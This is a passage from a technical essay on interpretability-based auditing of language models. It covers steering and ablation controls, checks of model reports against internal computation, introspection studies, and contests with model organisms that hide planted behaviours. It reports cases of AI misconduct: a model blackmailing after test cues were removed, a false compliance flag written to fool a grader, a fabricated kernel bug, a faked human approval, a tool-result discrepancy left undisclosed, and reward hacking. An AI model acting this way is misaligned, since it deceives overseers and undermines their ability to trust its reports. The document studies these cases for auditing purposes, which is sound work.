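When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the successful endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread across several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

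A toy experiment about rewards changed a description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. Steering the model with the difference also changed its choices.

Both edits show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that affects the model. They are less convincing evidence that the original description was true. Suppose a model is described as thinking about Finland when it is not. An auditor who changes "Finland" to "Sweden" and steers with the difference might still get a reply about Sweden, because the edit introduces Sweden whether or not the model was thinking about Finland. The auditor could test for this by repeating the procedure with claims known to be false. If those edits work just as often, success is weak evidence for the original claim.

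### Removing the signs of a test

The removal experiment with the most serious implications used the staged scenario about the email assistant and the executive's affair. Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 words and word fragments that suggested an artificial situation, such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They removed the J-lens directions for these from Sonnet 4.5 at every position in the layers between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. They ran each of six prompts 30 times with the removal and 30 times without it.

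Without the removal, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. With the removal, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was not the only reason for its good behaviour.

The fall from 71% to 3% is weaker evidence than it looks. A J-lens direction by definition makes the model more likely to produce a word, so removing it should make "test" and "scenario" harder to write even if the model still recognises the situation. The blackmail attempts are better evidence, because none of the removed words relates to blackmail. If the 360 runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall on the predicted side by chance only about once in 10,000 times. But this calculation doesn't show whether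 the removal took away the model's recognition of the situation or damaged the model more generally.

### Damage from the change itself

A network given an activation unlike any it normally produces may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. This general damage is unlikely to change an answer from "8" to exactly "6", or from Austin to Sacramento, but it could much more easily make a model a little less careful. An auditor should therefore ask for better controls when the prediction is only that behaviour will get worse.

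The usual control is to use random directions, but simply removing them is an unfair comparison because it would barely disturb the network. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, 28 random directions together contain on average less than 1% of the squared length, whereas the directions under study may be strongly active. A fairer control makes a random change of the same size, or removes 28 unrelated concepts that are equally active. The published comparison for the blackmail result is between runs with the removal and runs with no change, so it doesn't rule out damage to the network as the cause.

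Gurnee and colleagues did use matched controls in another experiment. They gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a country or other concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the range where J-lens readouts make sense hardly affected how well the model named France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. Reducing another concept of the same kind by an equal amount had a much smaller effect. General damage to the model is unlikely to harm one task so much and leave the other nearly intact.

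Another good control is a model that shouldn't depend on the removed concept. The same team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The training also made it more honest when nobody interrupted. On a test about reporting a software bug that an agent had faked, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The removal therefore mainly affected the model that had learned to use those concepts.

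The result was less clear on a test about hidden instructions to deceive users. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The original model may have used some of the same concepts, or the removal may have done some general damage.

### Pathways that the network wasn't using

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023. A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a network receives a number x and stores it as the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is

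output = 2 × second number + third number

On ordinary inputs, the second number is always 0, so the network copies the third. The first number also equals x, but the network never uses it.

For x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and 5. Now suppose someone believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) holds the value of x. To test this, they run the network on 1 but replace the part of the activation along that direction with the corresponding part from the run on 5. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of the difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is

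2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The test appears to succeed perfectly, but it hasn't changed the third number, which is the one the network uses. The direction seemed to hold x because of the first number, and changing it affected the output because of the second. Testing the first two numbers separately would reveal the mistake, since changing the first alone does nothing and the second never varies on ordinary inputs.

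Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also reject explanations most people would consider correct. Networks often spread a result over several components, and a direction that captures the result may well include parts that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The example above is still a mistake, even if the definition is too broad.

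An intervention is most likely to work through an unused pathway when its direction was found by searching for the one that best produces the desired output. J-lens vectors are averaged over many other prompts, and "spider" was already active in the readout before the swap, so that swap is less likely to have worked through an unused pathway. Swaps also tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present. This may support the same conclusion, but the swap formula makes a smaller change when the original concept is weak, which alone might explain the failures.

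### Effects that don't appear

A network can also compensate when some of its components are switched off. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the one in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana. When they switched off the components that copied the correct name into the output, other components partly took over. Anyone judging by the output alone would have underestimated how much the original components contributed.

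Later layers may also recompute a removed result from other information in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found a way to block this when they compared the part of a concept that the J-lens can express with the remainder. They built directions for unstated middle steps such as "China" without using the J-lens, then split each direction into these two parts. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. They then swapped the remainder again while holding the expressible part at its value from the unchanged run. The success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect depended on later layers converting it into a form that the lens can express.

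The choice of direction can also hide an effect. Claude correctly answered that the composer of *Swan Lake* was Russian. Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, didn't change the answer, but swapping the template-lens directions for the composers' full names changed it to German. An auditor who had tried only the first swap might have concluded that the model didn't use the composer's identity.

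When a change has no effect, it makes sense to try another direction, apply the change at several layers and block likely backup routes. Each addition to the intervention makes damage to the network more likely, so a larger intervention needs more controls.

### Belief, instruction or disposition

Even a well-controlled intervention may not settle what the state is. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reward experiment has several explanations. The state may have represented a belief that even numbers earn a reward. It may have represented the task's instructions, in which case steering worked much like adding a line to the prompt. Or it may have been only a disposition to produce certain numbers. Steering would have the same effect in all three cases.

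An auditor can separate some of these explanations by choosing a task where they predict different answers. Suppose steering towards "even numbers are penalized" makes the model choose odd numbers. The auditor could then tell the model to earn as little reward as possible. The model should still choose odd numbers if the steering only gave it a tendency to choose them, but should switch to even numbers if the steering changed its representation of the rule.

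Gurnee and colleagues replaced a network's internal state for France with its state for China while the network answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Each answer changed to the correct one for China. Across four kinds of question and several countries, 42 of 48 swaps worked. A tendency to say "Beijing" wouldn't explain a correct answer about the continent, so the swapped state behaved like information that different parts of the network can use. The same test failed for all 48 swaps of number words at normal strength, so the finding doesn't hold for every kind of concept.

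Distinguishing a belief from an instruction is much harder, because a model that has read "even numbers are penalized" will usually act as if it were true. The blackmail experiment is as ambiguous as the NLA readings of evaluation awareness, since the removed directions might have represented only an impression that the emails read like fiction. An auditor could look for cases where a model would have that impression without believing it was being tested, such as a real email exchange that reads like a thriller. Until someone runs such a test, the auditor can report that removing the directions made blackmail more likely, but not that the model had behaved well because it believed it was being tested.

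## Comparing what the system reported with what it computed

Once an internal result has passed these tests, an auditor can compare it with the system's account of what it did. If the two differ, the system may have lied, left something out, or been wrong about how it works. The activations alone seldom show which.

### From a report to a prediction

Suppose a lending model writes, "I declined this application because the applicant's income is too low." The sentence claims that the income is below the lender's minimum and that this was the reason for the refusal. Anyone with the file can check the first claim. The second is about the network, so an auditor has to be able to run that model to check it.

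The auditor should then write down what the activations would contain if the claim were true. Some representation of income should be present before the model produces its decision, and raising it should turn the refusal into an approval. If the auditor suspects that age was the real reason, they should also predict that, if the claim is true, changing the model's estimate of the applicant's age will make no difference. With the prediction in writing, the auditor can't later accept whatever words happen to appear in a readout.

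The readings have to come from positions before the report. Once the model has written "income", later activations will represent income because the word is in the text, and they will seem to confirm the explanation regardless of how the model reached its decision. Questioning the model afterwards has a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues that it hadn't combined when it acted, and that the answer is useful only if the model is honest.

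If the tested readings contradict the report, the auditor has to classify the mismatch. The four labels in this table are a working proposal, not an established standard.

| Label | What is wrong with the report | Evidence that the label needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | It leaves out a result that its recipient needed | The network held the result before it reported, and the result appears nowhere in the output |
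| Substitution | It gives one result where the recipient expects another | The network had both results, and changing the one it reported changes the report |
| Mistaken explanation | It describes a process that the network did not follow | Interventions contradict the stated process, and nothing suggests that the network held a correct description |
| Knowing falsehood | It conflicts with a result that the network had already reached | The network held the conflicting result beforehand, could have reported it, and was using it when it made the statement |

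An omission counts only if the recipient asked for the result or would have acted differently with it.

"Knowing falsehood" needs the most evidence because it comes closest to an accusation of lying. The customer service model that falsely confirms a refund may not have used the information about the failed payment when it wrote the reply. But suppose it also discourages the customer from checking their bank account, and stops doing so when the auditor removes the representation of the failed payment from its activations. Then that representation was influencing the reply. "Knowing" here does not imply awareness. If the evidence is incomplete, the auditor can record that the statement was false and leave open whether the model knew.

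### The tool that returned 492

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, automated audit tests found that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one example. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt, which Anthropic has redacted, said that the user could not see tool outputs for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately.

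The number is correct, so the problem is the implied claim that it came from the tool. If it did, the answer should depend on the tool's output. If the model relied on its own calculation, 491 should be present inside the model before the tool returned anything, and the answer should depend on that earlier value.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and later went back to this stored answer instead of using the tool's result. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at the tokens leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

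They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular part of the output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model drew on both for its final answer, but more strongly on its own earlier result.

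The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from, because it doesn't depend on the NLA and the relevant features were active before the tool call, but it is still an estimate. A more direct test would be to replace the stored 491 with 481 and check whether the model then reports 481.

There is much less evidence about deception. The references to deception appeared at only one token, whereas true claims in NLA descriptions tend to recur at several. Their absence from earlier tokens doesn't rule out a plan either, because the NLA might have missed it or it might have been clearer at another layer.

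On this evidence the case is an omission, because the user would have wanted to know that the tool had returned a different result. It is probably also a substitution, because the model gave its own result where the user expected the tool's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 uses a stronger description in one of its section headings, "Misrepresenting tool results". Whether that description fits this case depends on the wording of the reply. "The answer is 491" leaves out the conflict. If the model instead wrote "The tool returned 491", the statement would be false, and the auditor would have to consider whether it was a knowing falsehood.

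### "Hiding" and "secret"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* may describe the same incident, which it calls "silent override". In the same pre-release audit, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value without disclosing the change. The system prompt again treated tool calls as private. The J-lens readout contained "hiding" at the boundary of the tool call and "secret" immediately after the wrong output appeared.

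The description of the silent override gives no numbers, so it doesn't establish that the two transcripts are the same. An auditor would have to compare the transcripts before counting them as two incidents or treating the NLA and the J-lens as two readings of one incident.

"Hiding" can't refer to the discrepancy, because the tool hadn't returned anything yet. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt's description of tool calls as private. That description could also explain "secret", though this word is harder to interpret. It appeared before the model answered, so if the transcripts are the same, it might seem to count against the view that the model had no plan to deceive. An auditor could test the privacy explanation by keeping the system prompt and letting the tool return the right answer. If "secret" still appears, it probably has nothing to do with the override.

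### False statements about the model's own work

During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told to complete a task without using macros, which are stored commands that expand into longer ones. It used one and put the false line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions contained explicit reasoning about a grader and presented the flag as a way to mislead it. The model's output contained none of this reasoning.

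The script alone shows that the flag is false, because it also contains the macro. The activations can help determine whether the model knew the flag was false when it wrote it. The NLA's descriptions suggest that it did, and the flag has no obvious purpose except to claim compliance. But the flag is at the top of the script, and a model writes from top to bottom, so it may have written the flag while it still intended to comply. The auditor therefore needs to check whether the network already represented the macro at that point. Another test would be to edit the grader out of the NLA's description, steer the model with the difference, and see whether it still writes the flag.

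Two other cases from the Opus 4.6 audit depend less on interpreting activations. In one, the model looked for a bug in an operating system's kernel, found none, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" then stayed in the readout while the model wavered between faking a bug and trying once more to find a real one.

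A model that decides to insert a bug can't also be mistaken about having found it. The transcript alone therefore supports calling the claim a knowing falsehood. In the readout, signs of the fabrication appear slightly earlier than they do in the text.

In the other case, the model had a subagent, a second AI process working for it, approve its action, and then used the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the readout as the model wrote the message. The record of who issued the approval is stronger evidence than either word.

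### Carrying the one

A model's explanation can be false without concealing anything. The 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced the question about Dallas also examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, the model's reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

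If that explanation were right, the network would hold a carried 1 and add it to 3 and 5, and removing the 1 would change the answer from 95 to 85. The pathways that the researchers traced worked differently, so the model had described a correct method of addition that it had not used.

"Mistaken explanation" fits because nothing suggests that the network contained a description of its actual method and output a different one. It probably learned the explanation from text in which people describe how they add. The features came from a substitute model, though, as in the Dallas experiment.

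An explanation can also give the right steps but be wrong about how the network carried out each one. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values appeared in the readout in order, and Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that order by replacing activations at different depths. If the model had said that it added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7, its explanation would have matched the evidence. If it had also said that it carried a one when adding 4 and 17, that claim would need a separate test.

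### Whether a network can report its internal results

A report counts as a knowing falsehood only if the network could have reported the conflicting result. The best evidence that networks can report at least some results comes from the experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped an item that a model had chosen. Swaps inside the J-space succeeded in 59% of trials, while equally large swaps outside it succeeded in 5%. When the researchers repeated the swaps outside the J-space while holding the relevant J-lens values at their original levels, the success rate fell from 5% to zero, so those successes had apparently depended on later layers converting the change into J-space form.

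The same team also identified some of the attention heads that make reports possible. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token position to another. In the experiment with planted concepts such as "lightning", the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that were best at relaying J-lens vectors. The rate at which the model named the planted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate.

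Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached a much more negative conclusion in August. The study altered activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. It included sham runs with no change, so a model that always answered yes would do no better than guessing. The models' answers were at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007.

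The information was nevertheless available in the activations. Linear probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Probes on later layers made no mistakes on the test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of the Qwen model on 800 examples to report such changes, and the copy got all 200 test trials right. Models can therefore learn to report these changes, and the test can detect when they do.

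The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. The figure of 0.5007 comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on the Qwen and Mistral models that also had probes. The test of all eight models produced only 508 usable pairs, and two of the models often failed to give an answer the software could score.

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report. That may be too strong, because the probes don't show that the networks detected anything wrong. Any alteration leaves a trace, and a probe can learn to recognise it from labelled examples. But a network could carry that trace through every layer without computing a result such as "my activations have changed", in which case it would have had no such result to report.

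The wording of the question may also have hidden some information about the alterations. The Qwen model reported no change in every trial with a usable answer, but it reported lower confidence after real alterations. That confidence distinguished altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647, which is too weak for a useful alarm but means that some of this information reached the output.

### Introspection or something simpler

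*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) had already questioned the positive results. It says that for a report to count as introspection, the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't predict, and the model must represent something about those states rather than merely use them. The paper notes that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large could detect interventions reliably without monitoring anything in this sense.

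Some apparent successes don't meet even the condition about the input. In one earlier study, models had to predict labels for how strongly they held to a fact that the prompt contradicted. The researchers had calculated the labels from the models' own activations, so success looked like self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the same labels from the input embeddings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". In one test on Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%.

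Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that someone had planted a concept in their activations. They couldn't use the same Claude model, so they worked with open ones. They also added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as planted thoughts. When the researchers offered a manipulated prompt as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't establish introspection, but they explicitly don't conclude that models are incapable of it.

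The three sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different abilities. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model could *name* a concept, by measuring how highly it ranked the planted word at the point in its reply where it named a thought. They had developed this test from a reply whose opening they wrote themselves, including the claim to have detected something. Ferrara tested whether models could *detect* a change, using changes that did not correspond to any concept a model could name. A network may be able to report the content of a result without recognising that anyone tampered with it.

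The changes also differed. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that tend to affect what a model says, whereas Ferrara's alterations were not chosen for that effect. If most of an altered activation lies outside the J-space, the 5% result suggests the model should have trouble reporting it. Differences in size and training between Claude and the open models may matter too. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant J-lens vectors and equally disruptive random directions in a large open model, then ask it both whether anything changed and what changed. Sham and gaslight trials would serve as controls.

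The objection from Singh and colleagues also applies to the J-space experiments. If someone plants "lightning" and the model later names lightning, the planted concept has influenced a later word, but the model may not have monitored its internal states. That influence is enough for many audits. A statement that a payment failed is useful if it depends on the network's stored result, whatever the mechanism. Whether the model monitors its states matters more when someone asks it where a thought came from or how it reached an answer. Haiku's account of addition shows that a model can answer such a question fluently without access to the process.

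### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A chain of thought is also a report, and researchers can test part of it without reading activations. They ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the model answers B only with the hint, the hint probably caused the change, so an accurate chain of thought should mention it.

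In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. When the answer changed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with a loophole that earned a high reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

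These percentages don't measure how often written reasoning is misleading in general. A model can use a hint like "the professor favours B" within a single pass, without writing anything about it. In a follow-up the same year, METR used hints that models had to work through to benefit from, and the models almost always wrote about them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long calculations than about small influences on a choice, such as a user's apparent nationality.

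A model can also fail to mention something that influenced its answer. In a 2026 study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it always gave an odd number without the formula. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders can't easily check it.

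Gurnee and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 defends a choice it didn't make. They found pairs of options where the model clearly preferred one, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then wrote the other into the start of its reply. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases and ended its reply there in 11%. When they wrote in a factual error, or a preference that obviously didn't fit the person described, it defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

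Immediately after the option that Sonnet 4.5 liked less, "BUT" appeared much more strongly in the readout than in the control cases. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as an objection that the model didn't voice. If so, leaving it out is an omission, provided that the reader wanted the model's own view. The arguments that the model gave for the option are harder to classify. A model that finds a choice already written in its reply may reasonably assume that its task is to defend that choice, and its preference for improving animal welfare doesn't make good arguments for cheap food false. They become a mistaken explanation only if the model presents them as its reasons for choosing the option.

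Opus 4.6 has also shown the opposite mismatch, in which the written reasoning is right and the answer is wrong. Its calculations kept giving 24, but it repeatedly wrote 48 as its answer, a failure that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "answer thrashing". They had suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers. Anyone who could read the reasoning would have noticed the conflict, unlike a user who received only the final answer.

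## Measuring how often the readings are wrong

When an auditor concludes that a model left something out, the reading behind that conclusion could be wrong. If an NLA mistakenly adds "deception" to a description, the auditor blames the model for something it didn't do. If the NLA misses the model's suspicion that it is being tested, the auditor trusts the test result too much. The most direct way to measure how often these mistakes happen is to run the NLA on cases where someone already knows the answer.

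Researchers usually have to make their own test cases. They train a model organism, which is a model with a hidden property they chose, and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the property is. The auditor is often another language model, so the researchers can repeat the audit many times with and without a given tool. If the auditor finds the property in 30 of 100 trials without the tool and in 50 of 100 with it, the tool has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points.

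An auditor also needs to know how often a reader is wrong, which that gain doesn't measure. This takes two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the reader detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases without the property that it flags anyway. Auditors can measure sensitivity on model organisms, but to measure false alarms they need models or conversations that lack the property, which a contest can easily leave out.

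### Three planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- a model that gives hints about a word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it;
- a model that follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction was;
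- a model that answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender.

The secret word never appeared in the word model's training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. On tasks that required the secret, all three kinds of model did about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt.

The auditors were smaller language models, because people may have to audit systems more capable than any auditor they have. The auditors knew what kind of secret to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't. On everyday prompts, an auditor saw one exchange and, in some trials, a list of words or feature descriptions read from the activations. These readings raised its success rate in most settings. Readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret, either gave no help or misled the auditor,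 except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control matters because a small auditor might guess better with any list of suggestive words.

When prompts asked for the secret directly, the methods that worked best did not use the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues either wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had the model write the user's next message. They suggest that reading the activations worked less well here because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the activations may not contain it.

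Karvonen and colleagues later tried activation oracles on the same three kinds of secret. The table gives results for the direct prompts.

| Secret | Auditor's task in the original contest | Prompting tricks, without activations | Best earlier reading of activations | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A word | Name it in one guess | Little success | 4% | 21% |
| An encoded instruction | Describe it in five guesses | Over 90% | 52% | 59% |
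| The user's gender | Choose one of two | Over 90% | Better than the transcript alone | Better than the earlier readings |

The oracle found the secret word about five times as often as the next best reading, but it still failed in 79% of trials. Random guessing would almost never produce the right word, so the oracle was clearly getting information from the activations. Even so, a single answer that an auditor cannot check is probably wrong. For gender, by contrast, random guessing is right half the time, so even a useless reader can seem fairly accurate.

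### The model with 52 biases

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to hide a more complicated behavior, exploiting flaws in reward models. These models score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented a University of Oxford paper that listed 52 flaws supposedly common to all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They trained Haiku on documents about this paper, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for concealing that it was doing so. Haiku also exploited flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 habits.

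Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth had no access to the weights or the training data and didn't find it. Later the same year, Bricken and colleagues gave the task to automated agents. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a search engine for documents that revealed the objective.

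Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the contest with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on general text. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent won if it showed that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Agents with the NLA could do this without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

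The NLA hardly increased the number of separate habits that agents found, and it did not help agents that could search the text containing the Oxford documents. Those agents found the documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Agents with the complete training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the fault to be.

Anthropic built the NLA and also set the criteria for success. The researchers thought the earlier grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to its instructions and adjusted the instructions until the grader's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. The change was reasonable, but it favoured tools that read activations.

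It is also unclear whether the NLA's mentions of reward models came from the activations it was reading or from its own weights. The NLA began as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford documents. Li and colleagues found this problem in readers that had learned the relevant facts themselves. The doubt seriously weakens a claim that the model was representing reward-model bias at a particular word, but it hardly affects the search for the objective, since the traces in the NLA's weights also came from the suspect. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku, and counting how often the Oxford study came up, would give a false alarm rate for claims about particular words.

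*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a J-lens test that did compare the same model with a version without the hidden objective. The researchers read the activations at the start of replies to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", to requests that touched on a planted bias, and to questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt in the model with the objective, but for no prompts in the version without it. The logit lens found neither word even in the model with the objective.

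The two words produced no false alarms, which is a good result, but the researchers knew which words to count. Someone who didn't know would have seen them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", where "bias" might look like an ordinary association for a chatbot.

### A detection that could also be a false alarm

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The model first learned about ways to cheat from invented documents. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then taught it to cheat in practice, and later safety training improved its behaviour in chats but not on longer coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues compared a snapshot from each stage with a clean model on 40 ordinary coding requests. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the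 top ten in the readout.

The clean model produced almost none of these words, and all three snapshots of the cheating model produced many. The count rose after the coding stage and fell somewhat after safety training. In one example, a user asked for a function to validate credit card numbers, with no test that the model could cheat on. The readout still contained "fraud", "hidden" and "deliberately".

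That readout is a correct detection if the auditor wants to know whether training has given the model a tendency to deceive, but it is a false alarm if the auditor wants to know whether the model is deceiving this user and the model goes on to write an honest function. The words were also common after training on the documents alone, before any coding task had rewarded cheating, so they may partly reflect the content of those documents. An auditor should decide what a reader is meant to detect before counting its errors.

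### Contests with many models

A tool can do well on one model organism because of some peculiarity in how researchers made it. To reduce this risk, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms for *AuditBench*, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it.

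An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful addition, a helper model that wrote many different passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training not to confess, these tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little in any setting. Steering the audited model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. On models with stronger training not to confess, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the results worse.

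A tool could also produce good evidence that the agent then failed to use well. Some agents rarely used the tool, couldn't tell its useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A low score in such a contest may therefore reflect the agent's errors as well as the tool's.

These percentages are a poor measure of false positives, because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. All 56 models also had a hidden behavior, so the success rates can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues could add such models to the set and ask the agent for one guess, with "nothing found" as an allowed answer.

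A tool may also get credit for information that the auditor could have obtained by asking the model. *Pando* (2026) addresses this with models that follow a planted decision rule and give honest explanations, misleading ones, or none. When the explanations were honest, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. Most of the white-box methods did badly. The conditions without honest explanations are more relevant to an auditor who suspects concealment.

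Scoring rules can also make a reading method look more accurate than it is. *How to train your model organism* (2026), following an earlier study, scores the logit lens by how much probability it gives to words related to the known secret, and reports the best result from several layers. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which layer gives the best result. Picking the best of two or three layers probably inflates the score only slightly, but picking the best of sixty could inflate it a lot.

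### Unstated evaluation awareness

A commercial model has no planted secret to check the readings against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when trying to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its capabilities. In each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions. If any description indicated that the model recognised an evaluation, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness.

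By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, the researchers applied the method to 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The method flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

Two flags in 50 give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with 6% of its transcripts flagged might not differ from ordinary use. A flag on real use also may not be a mistake, because a model can wrongly suspect that a real conversation is a test, and the flag would then be correct about the model.

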